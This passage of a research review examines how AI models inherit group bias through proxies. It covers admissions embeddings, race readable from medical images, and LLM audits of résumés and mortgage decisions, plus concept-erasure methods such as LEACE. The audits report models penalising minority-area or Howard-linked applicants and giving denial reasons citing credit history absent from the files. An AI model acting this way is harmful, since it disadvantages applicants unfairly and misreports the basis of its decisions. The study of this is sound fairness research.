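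The researchers treated these scores as true and then added bias to them. They raised each man's score by a random amount that averaged b points, and lowered each woman's score by a random amount with the same average. A value of b = 1 therefore shifts the gap between men and women by an average of 2 points in men's favor. The researchers varied b from 0 to 2.5.

They converted the documents into text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields, then trained a form of linear regression to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 numbers per applicant. To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues, such as fraternity or sorority membership. They then averaged the difference between the regression's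 predictions for the two versions.

A short derivation predicts the size of this bias. The best guess at a biased score is the best guess at the true score, plus b times the probability that the applicant is a man, minus b times the probability that she is a woman. Switching the application from female to male raises the first probability and lowers the second by the same amount. So:

inherited bias = baseline bias + 2b × recoverability

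The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the true scores. Recoverability here means how far the switch moves the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (from certainly a woman to certainly a man). The formula assumes that the added bias depends only on gender.

Recoverability was 0.91. In a separate test, a model predicted the applicants' gender from the original embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, where 50% is chance. Deleting the gender field therefore left almost all of the information about gender in the data.

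The baseline was −0.64, so with no added bias the model slightly favoured the female versions. For b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18, meaning the same application would score about 1.2 points higher if it appeared to come from a man. The baseline's margin of error is ±0.56, so this gap could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7. The slope is much more certain, since the margin on recoverability is only ±0.01. For each extra point of b, the model inherits about 1.8 points of the 2-point gap.

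The measured bias broadly followed this line as b increased. The researchers then imagined a programme that admitted the top 20% by predicted score. The proportion of women among those admitted fell steeply, to almost zero at b = 2.5. The admitted students' true scores also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

A second embedding model gave a similar AUC for gender, 98.2%, but a recoverability of only 0.67. It would inherit about 1.3 points for each point of b. Two models can therefore rank people by gender almost equally well and still pass on quite different amounts of bias. The researchers also repeated the experiment with an advantage for white applicants, using only domestic applicants. The embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%, and the models again admitted fewer non-white students as the advantage grew. The researchers did not make white and non-white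 versions of these applications, so they have no equivalent figure for the inherited bias.

### Favouritism without a biased score

The baseline of −0.64 needs a separate explanation because nobody had tampered with those scores. Isley and colleagues show that a model can learn a bias from unbiased scores if its data lack a relevant feature.

In the earlier public service example, suppose the admissions staff still give 4 points for public service but nothing for gender. Of the women, 65% have done public service, compared with 35% of the men. If the model has no information about public service but can recover gender, it will predict 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points more for a woman than for an otherwise identical man. The same regression formula applies, but the deleted column is now the merit and gender is the proxy for it.

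The researchers think something similar happened with the real applications. When they gave the model a broader set of features, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly, the bias almost disappeared. After they adjusted the officers' scores for these features, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers therefore don't seem to have favoured women. The researchers suggest that a missing feature might also help explain the failure of Amazon's hiring tool, which people usually blame on prejudiced records.

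Supplying the missing information should end this kind of bias, as with the rescue agent and first-aid training. But a model trained on prejudiced scores will keep using gender however much information it has about the applicants' merits, because merit doesn't explain the scores.

### Choosing what to keep instead of what to remove

Isley and colleagues compared several remedies. Three of them start with the full embeddings and try to take gender out.

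Orthogonalization adjusts the data so that it no longer correlates with gender. It is related to concept erasure, which removes a concept from inside a model. If orthogonalization worked perfectly, the admitted class would have the same proportion of women as the applicants. Matching that proportion is a drawback if one group is better qualified. For example, if women are half the applicants but 60% of the strongest fifth, a perfectly orthogonalized model will turn away some of the best women. In the experiment, the orthogonalized model admitted a weaker class than the researchers' own method did and still showed moderate bias.

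Redaction removes the cues from the documents before the embedding model processes them, for example by changing "she" to "they". Swapping the cues then can't change the prediction, so the measured bias is zero by construction. But a model could predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%, using subtler patterns in the text. A model trained on biased scores can use those patterns too, and an auditor who tested only names and pronouns would pass that model. The same could happen with the rescue agent if a tester varied accents and surnames but the bonus now depended on something the tester hadn't thought of.

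Marginalization makes a prediction for the male and the female version of each application and averages them. This also guarantees a measured bias of zero. But the embedding model had favoured women because gender was a proxy for qualifications it couldn't detect. Averaging removed the proxy without supplying the missing information, so it penalised women who deserved their higher predictions.

The researchers' own method builds a description of each application from scratch, using only measures that admissions officers considered relevant. The researchers worked with the officers to list 396 such measures. Most came from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, and the rest from letters, essays and résumés. Language models then scored every application on these measures, producing what the researchers call a rubric embedding.

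Gender was much harder to recover from the rubric, with an AUC of 61.7%. Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias at any value of b, although they learned from the same biased scores as the others. They also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. The full embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but the true scores worse. This makes sense if the officers had relied almost entirely on what the rubric covers, because the extra information in the embeddings would then mainly help a model reproduce the bias.

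The rubric is in effect a new ontology for applicants. With it, the group preference largely disappeared even though training still rewarded it, which is the best evidence here for dissolution. However, people chose this ontology carefully for one purpose, and an agent that builds its own model of the world to predict as much as possible will probably end up with something closer to the full embeddings.

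The comparison also favoured the rubric, because officers from the same programme had helped design it and had awarded the scores that counted as true. Another check partly addresses this problem. For students who had enrolled in 2024, the researchers added a bias to first-year grades in quantitative courses instead of to the officers' scores. Models using the rubric still picked students with better real grades than the embedding models did.

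In another experiment, the researchers rewarded economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, and penalised everyone else. The rubric includes an applicant's major, so the models could learn this preference directly. Swapping gender cues still made almost no difference, but the admitted students' true scores fell as the reward grew, eventually below those of the students the embedding models chose. A rubric can prevent a preference for a group only if the features it keeps can't serve as proxies for that group.

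### Reading race from medical images

Medical images contain information about race that experts can't see, whereas a careful reader could have found many of the clues to gender in the admissions experiment. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These results include tests on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

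The researchers looked for an obvious explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. The models could still predict race after the researchers removed the information about bone density, and they usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Some models did better than chance on images reduced to four by four pixels. This is an extreme form of redundant encoding, because an engineer couldn't remove the information about race by deleting a particular part of the image.

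Later research has partly explained where the information comes from. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews several such studies. One found that the number of pixels in each shade of grey is enough to predict race. Another found that technical settings, such as the direction from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that the predictions depend largely on such non-biological differences, but because the project set out to find them, it is weaker evidence that nothing else contributes. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less well and did poorly at other hospitals. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports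 that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

For rebinding, it matters whether a proxy reflects the patients themselves or local habits. If a model recognises a group by how one hospital positions its patients, a preference attached to that cue may miss the group or apply to other people when another hospital uses the model.

Whether diagnostic models use race is a separate question. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was only 0.64. The X-rays themselves contain much more information about race, so training for diagnosis seems to have left most of it unused. This may be partly because the researchers had taken precautions, such as using only frontal images and randomly rotating and flipping them during training.

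They also tried cropping the images to a box around the lungs. On X-rays from a different hospital system, this reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected the diagnoses. On new images from the original source, cropping did not change how well the model predicted race.

Earlier research had found that diagnostic models missed disease more often in Black patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen, this gap tends to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at a single hospital. At a shared cut-off, the models gave some racial groups significantly more false alarms than others. But each model ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every group, with no significant differences. In most models, the groups with fewer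 false alarms also had more missed cases, as expected if their scores were lower overall. The study suggests checking the cut-off for each group and hospital before attributing the differences to the model.

The medical models could therefore recover race very well but seem to have made little use of it. A plausible reason is that training rewarded them for finding disease, and knowing a patient's race adds little to that when the image already shows the disease. If doctors had systematically recorded sick patients in one group as healthy, training would have rewarded the models differently.

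### Varying both conditions

Ceccon and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rebinding needs both a recoverable group and a biased training signal. They trained models on eight combinations of a data set and a protected attribute, without giving the models the attribute. In the most extreme condition, they changed every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group's training records to an unfavourable one. They then used unaltered records to measure how much the groups differed in the share of deserving people who got a favourable prediction.

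| What the model predicts (groups compared) | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original records | Gap with fully biased records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease (sex) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| High income (marital status) | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Low violent crime (ethnicity) | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High income (sex) | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin disease (skin type) | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
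| Good credit risk (age) | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending (ethnicity) | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment (ethnicity) | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The bias in the records was as strong as possible in every row, but it had a large effect only where the other features revealed the group. In the last two rows, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The first row also illustrates the other condition, because the X-rays revealed the patients' sex almost perfectly, yet the gap was only 0.01 until the researchers altered the records.

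The data sets differ in many other ways, so the pattern across rows could have another cause. The researchers therefore removed the features that best predicted the group, one at a time, and retrained the models. As the group became harder to recover, the same amount of bias in the records produced a smaller gap.

The models in the last two rows still learned from the biased records. Deserving people in the favoured group also became less likely to get a favourable prediction, because the models couldn't tell the groups apart well enough to penalise only one and so partly penalised both. This treats the groups more equally, but it is a poor result for anyone who hoped that a preference would become equal concern.

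In a further test, the researchers changed only 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes. In six of the eight cases, leaving the whole group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it with the biased records. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that training on biased records of a group can do more harm than training on no records of it.

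### How far the comparison with an agent holds

The formula from the admissions experiment multiplies the size of the bias by recoverability. If either is zero, the model inherits nothing beyond its baseline. After an agent changes its ontology, recoverability will often be above zero. The better its new model predicts how people speak, where they live and whom they marry, the more information it will contain about their old groups, even if it has no name for those groups.

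The second condition is much less certain to hold. A rescue agent that relearns its values from a log of old rescues meets it, but one that receives a new model of the world may not, because it may have only its own translation rule and no biased answers to match.

With some rules, this makes no difference. A probability map produces the same bonuses as training on biased scores, except that the agent calculates them on purpose. If the agent drops the term, there is no bonus, however easy it is to recognise Northerners. We can't learn from experiments on retrained models which rule an agent will follow, because retraining doesn't involve choosing a rule.

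A training signal could also come from a source other than the old decisions. If people rate the agent's rescues and tend to prefer Northerners, their ratings will reward favouritism whatever the translation rule was. The agent's goal might also reward favouritism, even if nobody is prejudiced. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that when a suspect characteristic helps predict a program's target, removing the obvious proxies merely leads the program to less obvious ones. For instance, if northern families donate more to the rescue service and the agent's reward includes donations, further training will push it towards any remaining sign of a northern family. An agent that isn't being trained has no such pressure to replace a lost proxy.

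An experiment closer to an ontology shift would first train an agent to favour a group that it can identify directly. The engineers would then replace the agent's description of people with one that omits the group but still allows it to be inferred. One copy of the agent would relearn from its old decisions, a second would get feedback from people with no preference, and a third would get no further training. The fairness results predict that the first copy will rebind, and they give some reason to expect the second to lose its preference over time. They make no prediction about the third, which most resembles the rescue agent.

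## Language models given applications with the group left out

An employer can ask a language model to judge a job application without training it on any past decisions, so label bias can reach the model only through its original training. The model also learned from that training which languages, hobbies and universities tend to go with which groups, and it brings those associations to every application it reads, even when race and sex are left out.

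A language model still has the category when a file omits it, so this isn't quite an ontology shift. A model choosing whom to rescue would know what a Northerner is even if no file contained the word, and could therefore identify Northerners more easily than an agent without the concept. But nobody is rewarding it for matching an old preference, as happens in retraining on biased scores. If its decisions still depend on proxies for the group, a proxy effect doesn't require a log of old decisions.

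### Guessing ethnicity and gender from résumés

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind with invented résumés for Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. A language model then wrote one neutral résumé for each job, with small weaknesses so that extra details could help or hurt the candidate.

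The researchers added four lines to these résumés: languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics and building computers. One for a Malay woman lists Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. They made five versions for each combination of gender and ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). With the neutral original, that made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all.

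The researchers first asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and graded the guesses by F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of people a model assigns to a group who belong there) with recall (the share of the group's members it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose 80 candidates are Malay and a model labels 50 people Malay, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8 (40 of 50), its recall is 0.5 (40 of 80), and its F1 is about 0.62 out of a possible 1. Averaged over the groups, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

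The researchers then removed the added lines one at a time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Lines left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. The score of 0.130 is close to the 0.10 that a model would get by guessing the same ethnicity for every candidate. No single clue revealed gender, and the model recognised it by combining several weak ones.

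The researchers removed languages last, so the 0.130 doesn't show how well a model could guess ethnicity from the other lines alone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, which all listed English as the only language and differed only in a section on interests and community involvement. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%. Deleting the languages line would therefore not reliably hide a candidate's background.

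In the Singapore study, human reviewers who saw all four lines scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity. The clues were deliberate stereotypes, and real résumés may contain subtler clues. The prompt also told the models to guess from stereotypes and to answer "unsure" only if a résumé had no markers at all. The scores therefore measure how well gender and ethnicity can be recovered from a résumé, not whether models use them when assessing applicants.

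### Whether the clues changed the choice

Tan and colleagues had 18 models choose between résumés in two ways. In the head-to-head test, each model compared a résumé containing the extra lines with the neutral one for the same job. It saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which counted as half a win. In the shortlisting test, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job.

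The gap between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons and 6.3 in shortlisting. Some of this is chance, since one group will always come out best, but the models agreed moderately to strongly on the order of the groups, which chance wouldn't produce. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest, with Chinese men most often first. Indian candidates did worst in the head-to-head comparisons and Malay women in shortlisting.

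Résumés from even the lowest-ranked groups usually beat the neutral one. In occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women, the average win rate was 64.8% for Chinese candidates, 60.8% for Caucasians, 59.3% for Malays and 58.0% for Indians. The neutral résumé probably lost more often because it lacked the extra section, which made the others look more complete.

Asking a model to write two or three sentences of reasons before deciding didn't reliably narrow the gap. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in shortlisting, but it narrowed for about half the models and widened for the rest. None of the study's four tests found a consistent direction. The paper suggests that explanations may amplify bias. That might be true of particular models, but these results don't establish a general effect.

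Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores. Minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, although the models could often tell the two groups apart. One possible reason is that all the résumés listed the same language. Another is that these candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them. A small preference could more easily change the outcome for the flawed candidates in Singapore.

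The Australian study also shows how a test can create a gap. When the researchers made the models choose one of two résumés, minority candidates seemed to succeed only 39% as often as Anglo ones, but the models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. Once the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent disadvantage vanished. The Singapore comparisons already allowed ties and used both orders, so this flaw can't explain their gaps.

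### Real mortgage applications in different neighbourhoods

Mortgage records allow a similar test with real applicants' finances. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took applications that American lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application by changing its location to a mostly White area of the same metropolitan region, keeping the applicant's income, loan, debts and other details the same. This produced 8,373 pairs across five states.

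The files omitted the applicant's race but stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, so the proxy was obvious. The two neighbourhoods' average incomes also differed, but the researchers kept them within 10% of each other.

They tested four small open models under several instructions. The table gives the average amount, in percentage points, by which the denial rate was higher for the minority-area version:

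| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the original applications but only 34.0% of the same applications when they were placed in White areas. A milder instruction to be fair and obey anti-discrimination law raised Qwen's average gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models. However, the researchers used a generic chat format instead of each model's own, which may have weakened the instructions' effect.

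The models also chose their reasons for denial from a standard list of nine. For applications denied in both versions, they usually gave more reasons when the home was in a minority area. Mistral barely changed its decisions, but in Hispanic areas of New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the White-area versions. It cited "other", a catch-all reason that an applicant can't correct or dispute, in 51.3% of these denials, compared with 7.7% for the White-area versions.

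The models sometimes justified denials by citing credit history, which no file contained. Llama Open Finance did so in 52.6% of denials in Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% of the matching denials in White areas. Llama 3.1 showed no such difference until the researchers told it to ignore the neighbourhood. That instruction halved its gap in denials, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority areas in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

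The models' reasons matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, so the models weren't simply reproducing what lenders had decided about these applicants. The match was often slightly worse for the minority-area version, even though that was the application the lender had seen. Most of the extra reasons were ones the lender hadn't given.

### Two universities and an interest rate

A university can also signal race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants. In some files they gave the applicant's race as Black or white. In others they gave only a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

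The table gives the extra interest for the Black applicant or Howard graduate in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A full file includes the applicant's credit score, income, loan amount and debts.

| Model | Race named, full file | University, full file | University, credit score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 | 27 |
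| Command R | 23 | 12 | −13 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 | 24 |

With full files, the average gap was 18 basis points when the file named the applicant's race and 9 when it gave the university instead, so the proxy preserved about half of the gap. That share ranged from almost all in the smaller Llama to almost none in Mistral. For comparison, the paper cites a gap of 13.1 basis points in real lending, or 6.5 after accounting for applicants' finances. According to the paper's text, three of the five models exceeded 13.1 when they had the university and a full file, but in its table only the larger Llama did, while three exceeded 6.5.

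Cook and Kazinnik also examined the models' internal activity. They fed in pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white" and recorded how the activity differed at each layer (one of the successive stages of processing). From these differences they extracted a direction that represents race. The names of the two universities produced strong, contrasting signals along this direction, while the rest of the sentence produced hardly any. They conclude that the proxy activates the same layers as an explicit mention of race.

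This is good evidence that the models associate the universities with race, but it doesn't establish that the association sets the interest rate. The paper shows the race directions for Mistral, whose average gap was only 1 basis point when it was given the university and a full file.

The researchers then adjusted the models' activity along the race direction. With universities and full files, the average size of the difference fell in four of the five models, by between 11% and 57%. But they had chosen the adjustment that gave the smallest difference on these same applicants, so some reduction was likely. Choosing the adjustment on one set of applicants and measuring its effect on another would be a stronger test.

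### Three explanations of the same gap

Suppose a model charges a Howard graduate more. It may have a preference against Black applicants and treat Howard as a sign of race, which is the closest of the three explanations to rebinding. It may instead respond to the word "Howard" itself, whoever the applicant is. Or it may treat the university as evidence about whether the applicant will repay. This last inference might also depend on race, if the model infers that the applicant is Black and treats Black borrowers as riskier.

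The studies rule out different alternatives:

| Study | Held fixed | Other controls | What could still explain a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qualifications and work history | Languages alone; type of job; résumé length; prompt wording | Mandarin may seem useful at work in Singapore |
| Chen and Xiao | Everything except interests and community involvement | Ties allowed; both orders | Almost no gap in scores to explain |
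| Agarwal and colleagues | The applicant's finances | Same metropolitan area; similar local income; real lenders' reasons | Guesses about credit history or house prices |
| Cook and Kazinnik | The applicant's finances | Race named outright; fuller files; the loan officer's race | Religion, location or prestige of the two universities |

In the Singapore control that added only languages to the applications, the Chinese version still won most often with four models, so robotics clubs and similar activities can't have caused the whole gap. The gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might reasonably count Mandarin as a small advantage even when the job description doesn't ask for it.

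Inference about credit is a serious alternative explanation for the mortgage audit's results because the files contained no credit score. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in that audit. In the other study, it charged Howard graduates 42 basis points more when given only their credit scores, but 4 more when given their full finances. This would be expected if the model used the proxy mainly to fill in missing information, although the two studies differ in both the proxy and the decision.

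The best evidence of a group preference comes from another of Cook and Kazinnik's experiments. Given only a credit score and the applicant's race, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when told it was a white loan officer, and 37 less when told it was a Black one. This looks like favouring one's own group, and an inference about risk can't easily explain it, because the applicant's credit risk doesn't depend on who handles the application. But the reversal didn't carry over when the applicant's university was used as a proxy for race. Howard graduates paid more under both officers, by 21 and 11 basis points. With full files, the differences shrank to 2 and 3.

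Other research shows that a model can respond to a feature without recognising the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statement. One model, OLMo 2, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' did. By contrast, GPT-5.2 suggested asking for a salary $1,239 higher when it had inferred that the user was Black than when it had inferred that the user was white, after the researchers accounted for the question, the intended race and the complexity of the wording. This is consistent with a response to the inferred group, though not one that disadvantages Black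 users.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal of race produced a gap in favour of Black users and another produced a gap in favour of white users. An agent that simply added a bonus in proportion to the probability of group membership would instead favour the same group under every signal, though the size of the bonus might vary.

A tester can separate the effect of a group from that of its proxy by stating the group outright and then varying the proxy. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with résumés that varied names, titles and pronouns separately from descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". Descriptions stereotypically associated with men raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A title such as "Mr." already stated the candidate's gender,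 so the wording probably mattered for its own sake or for what it suggested about the job. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of the eight combinations. In the flood, a tester could likewise tell the model that someone with a northern accent is not a Northerner, and any bonus that remained would be for the accent.

Often several explanations apply at once. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built about 60,000 résumés from American population statistics and divided each gap in scores into a part due to education and experience, a part due to names and addresses, and a remaining "direct" part. The first two parts both contributed in 53 of 120 tests. Only names and addresses contributed in 6, and only education and experience in another 6.

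The analysis found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the files gave neither race nor gender. The paper takes this to mean that models inferred the group and used it. But a model can infer the group only from something in the file, such as a name, which the analysis had counted separately. The analysis sorted some detailed variables into broader categories, so part of the "direct" effect may come from details that those categories missed.

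A fixed preference for a group should also have the same direction in different tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Howard graduates generally paid more for a loan, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that a set of 29 language models tended to favour Black and female candidates and to penalise disabled ones. Keita and colleagues cite a similar result for Black and female candidates from Karvonen and Marks, whose tests include one that signals race through college affiliation. Yet when Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates, every model estimated higher salaries for the male version. These studies used different models, so the conflict may not exist within any single model.

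The tested models are also getting old. Chen and Xiao's nine models include Google's Gemma 4, from 2026, but the newest models in the Singapore study date from late 2025, and both lending studies used models from around 2024. The size of the gaps in these studies is therefore a poor guide to what a lender's or employer's model would do at the end of 2026.

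## Experiments that remove the group from inside a model

A language model still has its concepts of race and gender when it reads an anonymous résumé, so some researchers have edited the model instead of the résumé. They find where the model's internal activity represents race or gender, remove that representation, and check whether its decisions change.

Removing the group from inside a model is the nearest experimental counterpart to an ontology shift, because the category disappears from the model's own description of a person. But these edits remove one concept and leave the rest, whereas an ontology shift gives the agent a new model of the world. An equivalent edit to a rescue agent would cut "Northerner" out of its world model but leave accents, districts and surnames in place.

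### A concept as a direction

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, the activations for texts about women tend to lie further along a certain direction than those for texts about men. Concept erasure changes the activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them.

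Suppose a model used only two numbers per person, and that they averaged (5, 6) for Northerners and (2, 2) for Southerners. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A person's position along this direction is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which averages 7.8 for Northerners and 2.8 for Southerners. The simplest kind of erasure, projection, subtracts that part of each person's activations:

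x′ = x − (x · u)u

Someone at (6, 5) has position 7.6 and moves to (1.44, −1.08). The two group averages both move to (0.32, −0.24).

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier trained in the usual way to tell two groups apart can do better than giving everyone the same answer if and only if the groups' average points differ. The averages matter because a linear classifier adds up weighted numbers, so its average score for a group is the score of the group's average point.

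LEACE makes the average activation the same for every group while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the group, and then reverses the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose erasure leaves Northerners at −2 or 2 and Southerners at −1 or 1, equally often. Both groups average 0, so a standard linear classifier learns nothing useful, but a program that ignores the minus signs can identify everyone's group.

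### What erasure leaves behind

Studies before LEACE had shown that a concept could seem to be gone from a model when it was still there. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text models against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the writer's group from the first network's activations. Even when the adversary did no better than chance, a new classifier trained on the same activations could still partly recover the group. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that were meant to be neutral after debiasing kept much of their old arrangement, and the distances between them still reflected the bias.

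Nonlinear methods have improved on this but not fully solved the problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several of them with nonlinear classifiers. On activations from a model already fine-tuned for its task, the best earlier method left race 12 or 13 percentage points more predictable than chance, depending on the data set, and gender 14 points. Their own method brought both close to chance. It reduced accuracy on the main task less in more capable models, which seem to keep group and task information more separate, and more when the data used for erasure linked the group more strongly to the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee that also covers nonlinear classifiers, but only under conditions that include perfect reconstruction of the original activations.

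A different problem arises when the group correlates with information the model needs. Suppose 80% of Northerners and 20% of Southerners have first-aid training, and the rescue agent represents training as 1 and its absence as 0. The average is 0.8 for Northerners and 0.2 for Southerners. To equalise the averages, an engineer can either remove the information about training or subtract 0.6 from every Northerner's value. The second option leaves a trained Northerner at 0.4 and a trained Southerner at 1, so the group is now easy to identify among people with the same training.

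He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this dilemma is general. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of trained and untrained people, and suppose the score reveals nothing about the group beyond what training reveals. If p and q are the shares of Northerners and Southerners with training, the gap between the two groups' averages is:

(m₁ − m₀)(p − q)

Erasing the group makes this gap zero. That is possible only if training and region are unrelated, the score no longer distinguishes trained from untrained people, or the group remains readable among people with the same training.

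He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and found such leftovers in all of them. With chest X-rays, they tried to erase whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The erasure seemed to work overall, because the erased data predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube. A test of whether an agent has lost a category should therefore compare people who are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.

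### Equal outcomes can require the category

Engineers might instead train a network to produce equal outcomes without directly editing its internal activity. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) that this tends to make the network represent the category more clearly.

They trained networks to judge photographs of faces, for example whether the person was smiling or attractive. During training, they added a penalty for scoring one group higher than another:

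penalty = λ × (average score of one group − average score of the other)²

They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. They did this for 72 pairs of judgement and attribute, with twelve values of λ for each. In 71 of the 72, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to predict, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In the networks that judged attractiveness, the classifier's accuracy on gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%, as the penalty increased.

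This happens because a network whose ordinary scores favour women can even them out by recognising men and raising their scores. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does this explicitly. A second output predicts the group, and the network adds a multiple of that prediction to the original score to get the final one. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. The researchers could also identify individuals who would have received a positive decision if they had appeared to belong to the other group.

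A rescue agent trained to save Northerners and Southerners at equal rates might therefore track who is a Northerner more closely than before. Its rescue rates would look impartial, but group membership would still influence whom it saved. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect this to happen with methods that train a network to hold no information about the group.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

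The most direct evidence that removing a category can remove a preference comes from hiring experiments. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from earlier findings that simply telling a model not to discriminate could eliminate racial and gender gaps. They used 111 real information technology résumés, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The models showed hardly any racial gap in this plain setting.

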